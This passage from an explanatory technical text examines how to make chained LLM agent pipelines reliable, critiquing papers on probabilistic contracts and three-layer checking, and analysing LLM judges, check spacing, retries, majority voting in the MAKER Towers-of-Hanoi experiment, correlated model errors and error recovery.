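Suppose the merging step gets 99.5% of files right if they contain no refunds, but only 90% if they do. Refunds appear in 5% of the test files, so the step passes its test with a success rate of 99%. Then the offices change their software, and half the files now contain refunds. The success rate falls to about 95%, although every file still meets the step's assumption and nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

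Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract that includes an assumption, a guarantee, and a list of the inputs that vary at random, with their probability distribution. All other inputs may take any value. A component satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the guarantee holds regardless of the other inputs. A buyer can then ask a supplier for a component that works in 90% of runs under a stated distribution.

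If two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the pair satisfies the combined contract with level β₁β₂, provided they have separate random inputs and neither controls a random input of the other. In a chain, each step's input is the previous step's output, so every handoff where a contract treats that input as random violates the second condition.

Delahaye and Caillaud avoid the problem with a *wrapper*. The second contract no longer specifies a distribution for the shared input, and a switch selects either a random value or the first component's real output. The guarantee has to hold for both positions of the switch. For the merging step, refunds may therefore appear in any number of files, and the guarantee's level can be at most 90%, the rate for the harder files. A language model's sampling draws can still count as random inputs, because each call makes its own.

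A designer who wants to multiply tested rates can use the rate on the hardest inputs the contract allows, narrow the assumption to exclude those inputs, or measure the step on the previous step's actual output. *Probabilistic Contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers availability as well as reliability. It also reduces checking whether a component satisfies a contract, or whether one contract refines another, to standard verification problems.

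### Contracts that allow for recovery

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts probabilistic contracts to language models. The contract separates *hard* constraints, which the agent must never break, from *soft* constraints, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract over a session of a given length if

- with probability at least p, it never breaks a hard constraint, and
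- with probability at least p, whenever it breaks more than a share δ of its soft constraints, it gets back within that limit in at most k steps.

A hard constraint on the agent that drafts the sales report might forbid changing a total, while soft constraints might cover tone and length. With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent is allowed to break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two, it has three steps to repair the draft.

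If an agent breaks a constraint in 1% of steps, repairing 95% of those violations raises its chance of getting through 100 steps with no unrepaired violation from 37% to 95%. With independent steps, the exact chance after n steps is 0.9995ⁿ, which still decays exponentially, but about 20 times more slowly than without repair, and reaches 37% after 2,000 steps. Bhardwaj describes recovery as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the decay looks linear only because heuses the union bound.

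#### The bound on drift

The paper's main theorem concerns *drift*, a score between 0 and 1 for how far an agent's behavior has moved from what its contract describes. Bhardwaj models it with a standard equation for a quantity that random noise pushes around and a restoring force pulls back:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the recovery mechanism, and the last term is noise. The two forces balance when α = γD, so drift settles around an average of

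D* = α/γ

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per turn, for instance, average drift would be 0.1.

The mathematics is sound, but the equation assumes that recovery gets stronger the further an agent has drifted, and whether it does is what a designer would want to know. The paper's condition for a useful bound, that γ is larger than α, is also weak. It guarantees only that average drift stays below 1, and the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

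The experiments don't support the equation either. Under the equation, turning recovery off sets γ to zero, so drift should keep growing. But when Bhardwaj tested this on four models, each one's measured drift was the same to three decimal places with recovery off as with it on. It was also the same with every constraint removed, which is surprising if the sessions were independent, as Bhardwaj describes them. In a separate test with 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.08 for eight turns, then roughly doubled to 0.17 by the last turn. Bhardwaj takes this as confirming the model, but drift was still rising when the sessions ended, so it hadn't settled.

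#### Conditions for chaining agents

Bhardwaj gives five conditions under which the contracts of two agents in a row combine.

| Condition | What it requires | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Interface compatibility | The first agent's output has the type that the second expects | Step 2 delivers rows with amounts and dates |
| Assumption discharge | The first agent's result and the handoff together imply the second's precondition | Step 2 delivers euros, and step 3 assumes euros |
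| Governance consistency | The second agent's rules forbid nothing that the first agent's rules allow | Step 3 may write the merged table, but step 4 may not, so the condition fails |
| Recovery independence | After the first agent recovers from an error, its output still meets the second's precondition | If step 2 converts Chicago's file again, no rows go missing |
| Conditional independence | After a good handoff, the second agent's chance of success doesn't depend on what happened inside the first | Step 3 is no less reliable after a difficult conversion |

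Governance consistency is too strict, since it rules out giving each step only the permissions it needs. Recovery independence is a useful addition to the chain rule, because a repair can easily break something the original output got right.

The last condition lets Bhardwaj multiply the success rates. If five agents each keep their contracts 95% of the time and four handoffs each work 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in at least 71% of runs. Without the condition, the union bound gives 67%. When all the agents use the same model, their shared weaknesses usually make failures fall in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no failure. Bhardwaj warns that 71% may be too optimistic in this case, but that is true only if one agent's success makes the next one's failure more likely, for example because a thorough answer fills up the next agent's context.

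#### What the tests measured

In the main experiment, seven models gave financial advice in 420 six-turn sessions. In half of the sessions, the model had the contract's rules in its prompt, and the harness sent back any answer that broke a soft constraint for revision. The other half used neither the rules nor the revision step. GPT-4o-mini judged every answer.

| | With the contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
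| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |
| Soft constraints met | 83% | 98% |
| Hard constraints met | 97.3% | 96.1% |

Bhardwaj calls the first row a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen. But Bhardwaj also writes that the same evaluator applied the same constraints to both groups. If so, the agents with contracts behaved worse; otherwise, the two numbers aren't comparable.

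The results for hard constraints are the better evidence. Compliance rose from 84% to 88% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.6, with no significant change for the other five models. The harness only logged hard violations and never asked for a revision, so these gains probably came from putting the rules in the prompt. The (p, δ, k) definition is still useful for specifying an agent's target, but a designer has to measure whether the agent meets it.

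### Whether three layers are necessary

In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues go further and argue that a safe agent needs its checks arranged in three separately certified layers, each guaranteeing what the next one assumes. The *user* layer compares the agent's plan with the user's intent and the rules before the agent observes anything. The *operational* layer then checks whether the system was certified for current conditions. The *functional* layer monitors the agent's movements as they happen.

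Their example is a robot that brings water to residents of a care home. The user layer rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours. The operational layer blocks a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way, and the functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

The paper combines the layers' reliabilities with the same tools as above. If the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, the union bound guarantees that all three work at least 77% of the time, and assuming independence gives 79%. If each layer also makes the next one's task easier, raising the second and third rates to 94% and 96%, the product is 86%.

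One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It starts from the union bound and adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. The paper presents the result, 83.0%, as a lower bound, but its exact figure for the same case is 82.6%, and a lower bound can't be higher than the exact value. Adding back all three pairs overcounts the runs in which every layer fails, so the formula gives an upper bound. Adding back only two of the pairs gives a valid lower bound, here 81%. The paper's illustrative figures of 82.6% and 86% are also inconsistent, because both come from exact formulas and should agree.

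The claim that three stages are necessary rests on three requirements. The system must authorize the plan before the agent observes the world, verify the conditions once sensors have reported them, and verify the movements as they happen. Bensalem and colleagues prove that any design with fewer than three stages either violates a requirement or "implicitly" reconstructs the three-stage structure. A single program that ran all three checks at the right times would therefore count as having three stages. No working design could be a counterexample, so the proof adds little to the requirements.

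Those requirements don't fit every agent. The finance director can't approve the sales report before step 5 has written it, so authorization has to wait for information the agent gathers. Producing the report also involves no physical movement for a functional layer to monitor. But new information does arrive at each handoff, and the argument gives no reason to check it in exactly three places.

The paper reports no experiments, but it makes the sound and useful point that a check can't run before the facts it needs exist. For example, if the agent writes the plan for the sales report on 15 September, a check on that plan can't confirm the exchange rate of 30 September.

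### The effect of one check

Suppose a step is wrong 2% of the time, and a check after it catches 80% of wrong outputs but also rejects 5% of right ones. Each attempt then has four possible outcomes, because the output can be right or wrong and the check can accept or reject it.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Output is wrong | 0.4% | 1.6% |

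If the check rejects an output, the harness runs the step again, and it continues until the check accepts one. Suppose also that every retry is *fresh*, with the same 2% chance of error whatever happened before. Accepted outputs make up 93.5% of attempts, and 0.4 of those 93.5 points are wrong, so the step's error rate falls from 2% to 0.43%. In general, with an error rate e, a share d of errors caught and a false alarm rate f, the new error rate is

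e′ = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Over 30 independent steps, the chance of success rises from 55% to 88%. Each step takes about 1.07 attempts on average (1/0.935), so the chain does about 7% more work, not counting the checks.

The next table compares other checks on the same 30 steps. The last two rows use the rates at which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged wrong and right runs in Rahman and colleagues' tests on software tasks. The models judged whole runs, so these rows only illustrate what such rates would mean for single steps.

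| Errors caught | False alarms | Success over 30 steps | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | | 55% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 73% | 1.06 |
| 80% | 5% | 88% | 1.07 |
| 80% | 30% | 84% | 1.45 |
| 95% | 5% | 97% | 1.07 |
| 82% (GPT-5.5) | 55% | 78% | 2.25 |
| 32% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 17% | 61% | 1.21 |

False alarms mainly cost money, while missed errors make the chain less reliable. A judge that rejects half of all good work can therefore still be worth using if steps are cheap to repeat. The formula also shows that a check reduces errors only if it rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones (d > f). A judge that rejects both equally often makes the harness repeat work without reducing errors.

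Even with the good check, three out of four rejections are false alarms (4.9 of 6.5), because right outputs are much more common than wrong ones. The harness therefore shouldn't report a rejection to the model as a wrong answer. It can report what the check found or run the step again.

### When retries repeat the mistake

Fresh retries are a generous assumption. A model that misreads the company's rule about exchange rates will probably misread it again, and the harness will send the same wrong amounts back to the check. If the check is a model whose verdict varies from one call to the next, each retry gives the error another chance to get through. A judge that catches it 80% of the time accepts it within three tries with probability

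1 − 0.8³ = 49%

| Tries | Chance that a recurring error has passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

If a check can give different results for the same output, a harness that retries until something passes will eventually accept an error. Checks written in ordinary code avoid this because they return the same result every time, but if such a check wrongly rejects an output, retrying with the same output won't help.

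Suppose each of the 30 steps is either right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. With a retry limit, the harness stops and asks a person if the check rejects every permitted attempt at a step.

| Attempts allowed per step | Right result | Wrong result | Chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 87% |
| 2 | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| 3 | 54% | 19% | 27% |
| No limit | 55% | 45% | 0% |

Whatever the limit, the success rate doesn't exceed the 55% that the chain achieves without any check. The check can only turn wrong results into stopped runs, so its value depends on how much worse a wrong report is than a late one. With fresh retries, by contrast, a limit of three rejections in a row would stop fewer than 1% of chains.

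The harness can often determine which situation it is in by comparing the new output with the rejected one. Suppose Chicago's sales come back as €11 million again. After one rejection, there is a 25% chance that the figure is wrong. If the judge rejects the same figure a second time, the chance rises to 84%, and after a third rejection it is 99%. These numbers assume that the judge makes a fresh decision each time, which is doubtful if it shares the agent's misreading. After two rejections of the same output, the harness should probably switch to a different check or a person.

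### How far apart to place checks

Checking after every step can take more work than it saves, but checking only at the end may force the agent to repeat the whole chain. John Young solved a similar problem in 1974 for programs that saved their state in case the computer crashed.

Let c be the cost of a check, measured in steps of work, and λ the error rate per step. If the harness checks every n steps, checking costs c/n per step. A crash comes, on average, halfway through a block, so the computer has to repeat n/2 steps. Since crashes happen at a rate of λ per step, the repeated work costs λn/2 per step. The total overhead is

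c/n + λn/2

A larger n makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest spacing:

n = √(2c/λ)

If a check takes half as much work as a step and 1% of steps go wrong, the harness should check every √(2 × 0.5 / 0.01) = 10 steps.

Young's formula assumes crashes, which are obvious at once, whereas an agent's error, such as a wrong exchange rate, stays hidden until the next check. Its n/2 term is still right if the harness can then find the step where the error entered and keep the work before it. If the harness has to repeat the whole block, the overhead is about c/n + λn, and the best spacing falls to √(c/λ), or about 7 steps.

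| Steps between checks | Overhead if the harness repeats only from the error | Overhead if it repeats the whole block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 13% | 15% |
| 7 | 11% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 13% | 23% |

The overhead changes little as the spacing between checks goes from 5 to 10 steps, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the best spacing only halves.

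The formula also assumes that all steps are equally long and equally risky, and that every check uses the same resources. Errors must be rare enough that two seldom fall in the same block, and repeating the work must remove them. The check at the end of each block must catch every error, including those made at the block's start, and raise no false alarms.

The last of these assumptions does not hold for the sales report. With six steps, the formula would put one check at the end, but by then the text no longer includes the date of the exchange rate. A check has to run while the evidence is still available, or the harness has to carry the evidence forward.

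Differences in risk between steps matter just as much. In the earlier example where currency conversion caused nearly all the failures, 94.5% of reports were correct. Adding the 80% check after the conversion, with fresh retries, raises this to 98.4%. The same check on step 4's calculations raises it only to 94.6%. The formula gives a sensible number of checks for a long stretch of similar steps, but traces of failed runs show better where to put them.

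### Actions that can't be undone

Young's formula measures the harm from an error only by the work that must be repeated, but repeating work can't undo an action such as sending an email to the board. An irreversible action therefore needs its own check immediately beforehand, even if the last regular check was one step earlier.

To decide how much to spend on it, the designer can compare its cost with the harm it prevents. Suppose 5% of reports are still wrong when they reach step 6, and a wrong report costs the company €20,000 in corrections and bad decisions. A check that catches 80% of them prevents an average loss of

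0.05 × 0.8 × €20,000 = €800 per report

That would pay for a finance director's time many times over, even with some false alarms. A mistaken payment or a deleted database could cost far more, so even a very expensive check could be worthwhile.

Like the finance director's approval, the check has to apply to the exact file the agent sends. The harness should also recheck anything that could have changed since the last check, such as the address list.

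### Google's comparison of agent teams

Some designers have a coordinating agent divide up the work and check the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared this arrangement with others in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a team structure and a benchmark. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave single agents and teams the same total number of reasoning rounds.

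The best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figures don't count wrong answers, so they don't show that a coordinator prevents three-quarters of them. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because if a single agent fails on half its tasks, a group of agents can at most double that rate.

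The success rates show a much smaller difference.

| | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Error amplification from the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.466 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Team with a coordinator | 0.463 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Independent agents | 0.370 | 1.2 | 17.2 |

These averages match the results on four of the six benchmarks. Including the other two, which cover software engineering and command-line work, changes the averages to about 0.455, 0.440 and 0.380. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of all 260 configurations, error amplification didn't help predict performance once they included their other measures (p = 0.658).

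The coordinator did much better than the independent agents, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking, because the coordinator also planned and divided the work. Compared with a single agent, it added 285% overhead, using almost four times the resources, and did no better on average.

The average hides large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised success from 0.349 to 0.631. Its agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations in parallel before the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, success fell from 0.568 to 0.282. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, although each step took only a moment, and it spent much of its budget on messages.

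Kim and colleagues also suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough because it comes from dividing two estimated effects, one of which was not significantly different from zero. There are exceptions on both sides. On office tasks, where one agent already scored 0.629, a team of agents that discussed the work did slightly better. On command-line tasks, one agent scored only 0.344, but adding a coordinator made the result worse.

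A chain in which every step depends on the one before resembles the Minecraft tasks more than the financial research. For such a chain, the study gives little reason to add a coordinator just to catch errors, especially where a few lines of code could check the same handoff. The low score for independent agents also doesn't show how voting across several attempts at the same step would perform, because the harness only joined the agents' outputs and never compared them.

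## Repeating a step and voting on the result

Some steps can't be checked directly. Suppose the Lyon office records refunds only in free-text notes, such as "client unhappy, settled in full", and the agent has to decide which notes describe a refund. No table lists the right answers, and a short program can't determine them. But the harness can run the step several times and compare the answers.

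Engineers call this *redundancy*. In 1952 lectures, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Each signal travels along many lines at once, and at every stage a layer of majority votes corrects the lines that disagree with the rest. The voting parts are unreliable too, so the method works only if parts fail rarely and don't tend to fail together.

### A million moves without an error

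In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start in a stack on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and must end up on the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly. In an earlier study at Apple, leading models that wrote out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

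MAKER combines three methods.

1. Each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the reply gives the next move and the new position. The model never sees the rest of the history, so self-conditioning on old mistakes can't build up.

2. The harness samples replies until one answer leads every other by k votes. In the full run, k was 3.

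3. The harness discards suspect replies and samples again. A reply is suspect if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, for example because a disk is missing from the new position.

The length limit works because a model tends to keep writing when its reasoning has gone wrong. Replies up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, while longer ones were wrong about once in ten. In one reply, the model misread the position and repeated the same arguments until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

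Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, after testing several models on random moves. Some small models were about as accurate as larger reasoning models on a single move, and much cheaper.

MAKER made a million voted moves without an error, but in a single run. This result shows, with 95% confidence, that a voted move is wrong fewer than about three times in a million. At three in a million, a full run would succeed only 5% of the time, so the main reason to expect MAKER to succeed again is the mathematics of voting.

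### How large a lead a vote needs

Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability p, and all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because the wrong votes don't split.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Switching every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has a partner of this sort, the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them eventually wins, so the two chances add up to 1, and the right answer wins with probability

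1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A chain of s such steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. At p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one vote in a million goes wrong, so a chain of a million steps succeeds 36% of the time. Raising k to 4 cuts the error rate to one in 96 million, and the chain succeeds 99% of the time.

To find the k that gives the whole chain a chance of success t, we solve for it:

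k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

For a million steps and a 95% target, the right-hand side is 3.65 at p = 0.99 and 2.43 at p = 0.999. Since k must be a whole number, the required leads are 4 and 3.

| Success rate of one sample | k for 1,000 steps | k for 1 million steps | k for 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each vote added to the lead divides the error rate by the same factor. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999, that factor is 999, so a chain a thousand times as long needs a lead about one vote larger.

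A vote takes about k/(2p − 1) samples on average, which is 4.1 for p = 0.99 and k = 4. Voting also helps short chains, such as the sales report, where each step is 95% reliable. If the errors were independent and the harness could compare the answers, voting with a lead of two would raise the chance of a correct report from 74% to 98%. This would take a little over two samples per step on average.

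### How many steps to put to one vote

The harness could also ask for m moves per call and vote on the whole sequence. A sequence is right with probability p^m. Its strongest rival has one particular mistake in one particular place, with probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The right sequence is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as its rival, so the required lead hardly changes. But as m grows, more and more samples match neither sequence, and someone has to pay for those as well. Meyerson and colleagues put the cost per step, in units of generating one step once, at about

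k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

The next table applies this to a million steps at p = 0.99 with a 95% target.

| Steps per vote | Required lead | Cost compared with one pass without voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 times |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 times |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 times |
| 500 | 3 | 460 times |
| 1,000 | 3 | 70,000 times |

The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote, but slowly at first. Voting on ten steps at a time costs only about 10% more than voting on each step, and the formula leaves out the cost of repeating the instructions in every call. Bundling a few steps may therefore be cheapest, as long as the bundle stays well below 1/(1 − p) steps, which is 100 here.

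Finer splitting also creates more handoffs, and each can lose information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this trade-off without voting. If an agent's error rate rises by a with every step it already has in its context, and each handoff costs h in reliability, the best number of steps per agent in a long task is about

√(2h/a)

Anchan and Sen's formula has the same form as Young's formula for spacing checks. In their illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger, each handoff lowers the chance of success by 2%, and each earlier transaction adds 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Under these assumptions, the formula assigns four or five transactions to each agent. Anchan and Sen also measured both effects on a real ledger task with a small open-weight model. They predicted that agents with five transactions each would start to beat a single agent at about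 ten transactions. The divided system won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they didn't test the shorter ledgers on which the single agent should have won.

MAKER can make a million handoffs because each reply contains the complete position, which is all the next call needs to know about the game. If even one handoff in 10,000 lost something important, a million-step chain would almost certainly fail, however good the votes were. In the sales report, the merged table can pass from step to step in full, but an agent's impression of how the Lyon office words its refunds is harder to pass on.

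### What the puzzle made easy

Voting worked so well on this puzzle because four conditions held.

| Condition | In the puzzle | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is the most likely one at every step | The model gets about 99.9% of moves right | Fails if the model usually misreads the rule about closing rates |
| The harness can compare answers exactly | A reply is a short list of numbers | Holds for a total, but two good drafts rarely match |
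| Someone supplies a correct plan | Every prompt contains a strategy that solves the puzzle | The designer has to write the six steps and their contracts |
| Errors are nearly independent | In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong twice | Fails if every sample misreads a rule in the same way |

If the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, voting makes the result worse. The formula shows this for two competing answers.

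| Lead required | Right answer wins at p = 0.9 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

One such step can make a long chain likely to fail. If a million-step chain has a single step at p = 0.4, it can succeed at most 23% of the time when an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, and at most 16% when it needs a four-vote lead. If the wrong answers are split, though, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is still the most common.

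The vote may not reveal an error. A model that misreads the exchange-rate rule 95% of the time will usually return the same wrong conversion three times in a row, and that agreement looks the same as agreement on the right one.

### Errors that repeat

Even in the puzzle, errors were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves in the whole run, but there were many more when the harness accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding those replies barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the repeated errors.

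Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the published samples, both wrong answers came from reading the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. This made disk 14 appear to be at the top of its peg when it was at the bottom, so moving disk 13 onto it looked legal. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. If the misreading had been a little more common, the wrong answer would have won. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one confusing phrasing doesn't affect them all.

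The more reliable the steps, the more damage a small correlation does. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If both have the error rate e and their errors have the correlation ρ, it becomes

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

If each run of a step has an error probability of e = 0.001 and errors are independent, two runs both err once in a million times. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises this to 11 in a million, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 300 in a million.

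#### Programs written by different people

Long before language models, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million more.

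Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes arose because the students, though they worked separately, found the same parts of the problem hard. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

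Knight and Leveson's result means that a vote may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but they tested only one small problem and did not conclude that the method was useless. Cost also limited the method at the time, since five versions meant paying for about five programs. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with multiple versions again.

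#### Answers from different language models

Using several language models instead of one doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

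Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent voters a panel is worth. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

With nine models from seven families and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would give only 2.6. The next table shows how the panel did on three tests of whether one sentence follows from or best explains others. The last row is from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

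| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These comparisons somewhat favor the single model, because the researchers could see which model had done best. In Kohli's tests, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed widely on many items. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

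Choosing models from different companies helps less than their lower correlation suggests. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the correlation fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but both models in a mixed-family pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal activations, mixed-family pairs accepted slightly more false claims together than same-family pairs did. A less similar model may make more mistakes of its own.

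Voting can produce the right answer only if at least one voter gives it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. A vote among these models could therefore be right on at most 95% of the problems.

These studies used questions that were hard for many models, whereas almost every move was easy for MAKER's model, which made occasional slips. Different samples rarely contain the same slip, but they often share an error when a step is too hard for the model. MAKER's success is therefore good evidence that voting removes slips, but weak evidence about harder steps.

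### Solving the puzzle with a short program

An obvious objection to MAKER is that solving Towers of Hanoi doesn't require a million calls to a language model. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, written about Apple's earlier study, notes that any introductory computer science student should be able to write the algorithm. A language model can write it too. O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down* describes asking a model for a program, which worked perfectly.

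Meyerson and colleagues agree that code can solve the puzzle, but say that producing solutions "is not the point". They wanted to test whether a system of language models could carry out a very long task, and the puzzle makes it easy to vary the length and check every move. They also defend requiring zero errors, since some safety-critical work tolerates none.

The reply justifies the experiment, but the objection still matters to a designer. Code could do steps 2 to 4 of the sales report, just as it can solve the puzzle. A few lines of code could also have checked each puzzle move against the strategy, so voting wasn't the only way to catch the errors. Voting is more useful for steps like reading Lyon's notes, where the answer is short and exact but nobody can write down a rule for finding it.

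Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version without a supplied plan. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into smaller ones, and other agents voted on the proposals and on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Agents can thus vote on a plan, although the final answer was still a single number. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, the company whose lab built MAKER, describes idea generation and planning as the next step.

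When answers don't match exactly, a model can merge them. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes an agent for physics olympiad problems that writes four solutions to part of a problem. The model checks the solutions in pairs for errors, writes a corrected solution from each pair, then merges the two results. The reasoning is that it's easier to tell which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than to judge a single solution. But if both solutions contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

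### When to vote and when to check

Where a direct check is available, such as looking up an exchange rate, it is usually better than voting because it can catch a mistake that every sample shares. Suppose a model misreads its instructions on 1% of inputs, every time, and makes random slips on 4% of the rest. A chain of 30 such steps succeeds about 22% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three removes nearly all the slips and raises this to 74%, but more votes can't remove the misreadings, because every sample repeats them.

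Designers can test whether voting is worth the extra runs by running the step twice on several hundred typical inputs and counting how often the two results differ. Voting can't lower the error rate by more than this disagreement rate, so if the results differ on 2% of inputs, the gain is at most two percentage points. The test doesn't require known answers.

If the correct answers are known, the designer can also count the inputs that both runs got wrong. For a step with a 5% error rate, both runs would be wrong on two or three inputs in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 30, voting won't remove most of the errors, and the step needs a clearer instruction, a direct check or a person.

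The harness can also combine checks with votes, as MAKER does, by running quick checks on each sample and counting only those that pass. It needs a limit on the number of votes, as it does on retries. If no answer has a clear lead after ten votes on one of Lyon's notes, a person should read the note. For the draft in step 5, the harness can put single claims to a vote, such as whether Chicago's sales rose in euros, and take the wording from one sample.

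## Recovering after a check fails

Suppose a check on the draft recalculates the company's growth from the offices' original files and gets 0% instead of the draft's 3.3%. Correcting the report then takes six tasks.

1. Hold back the later steps, above all the email to the board.
2. Confirm the alarm with other evidence, because most alarms may be false when errors are rare.
3. Find the step whose contract failed first.
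4. Find everything that relied on that step's output.
5. Repair the output, and undo any effects it had outside the chain.
6. Run the checks again on the new outputs, then resume.

The harness has to organize recovery because agents rarely do it themselves. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, no response fully removed the wrong state.

### Which side broke the contract

The search starts at the step where the alarm went off and looks at both halves of its contract.

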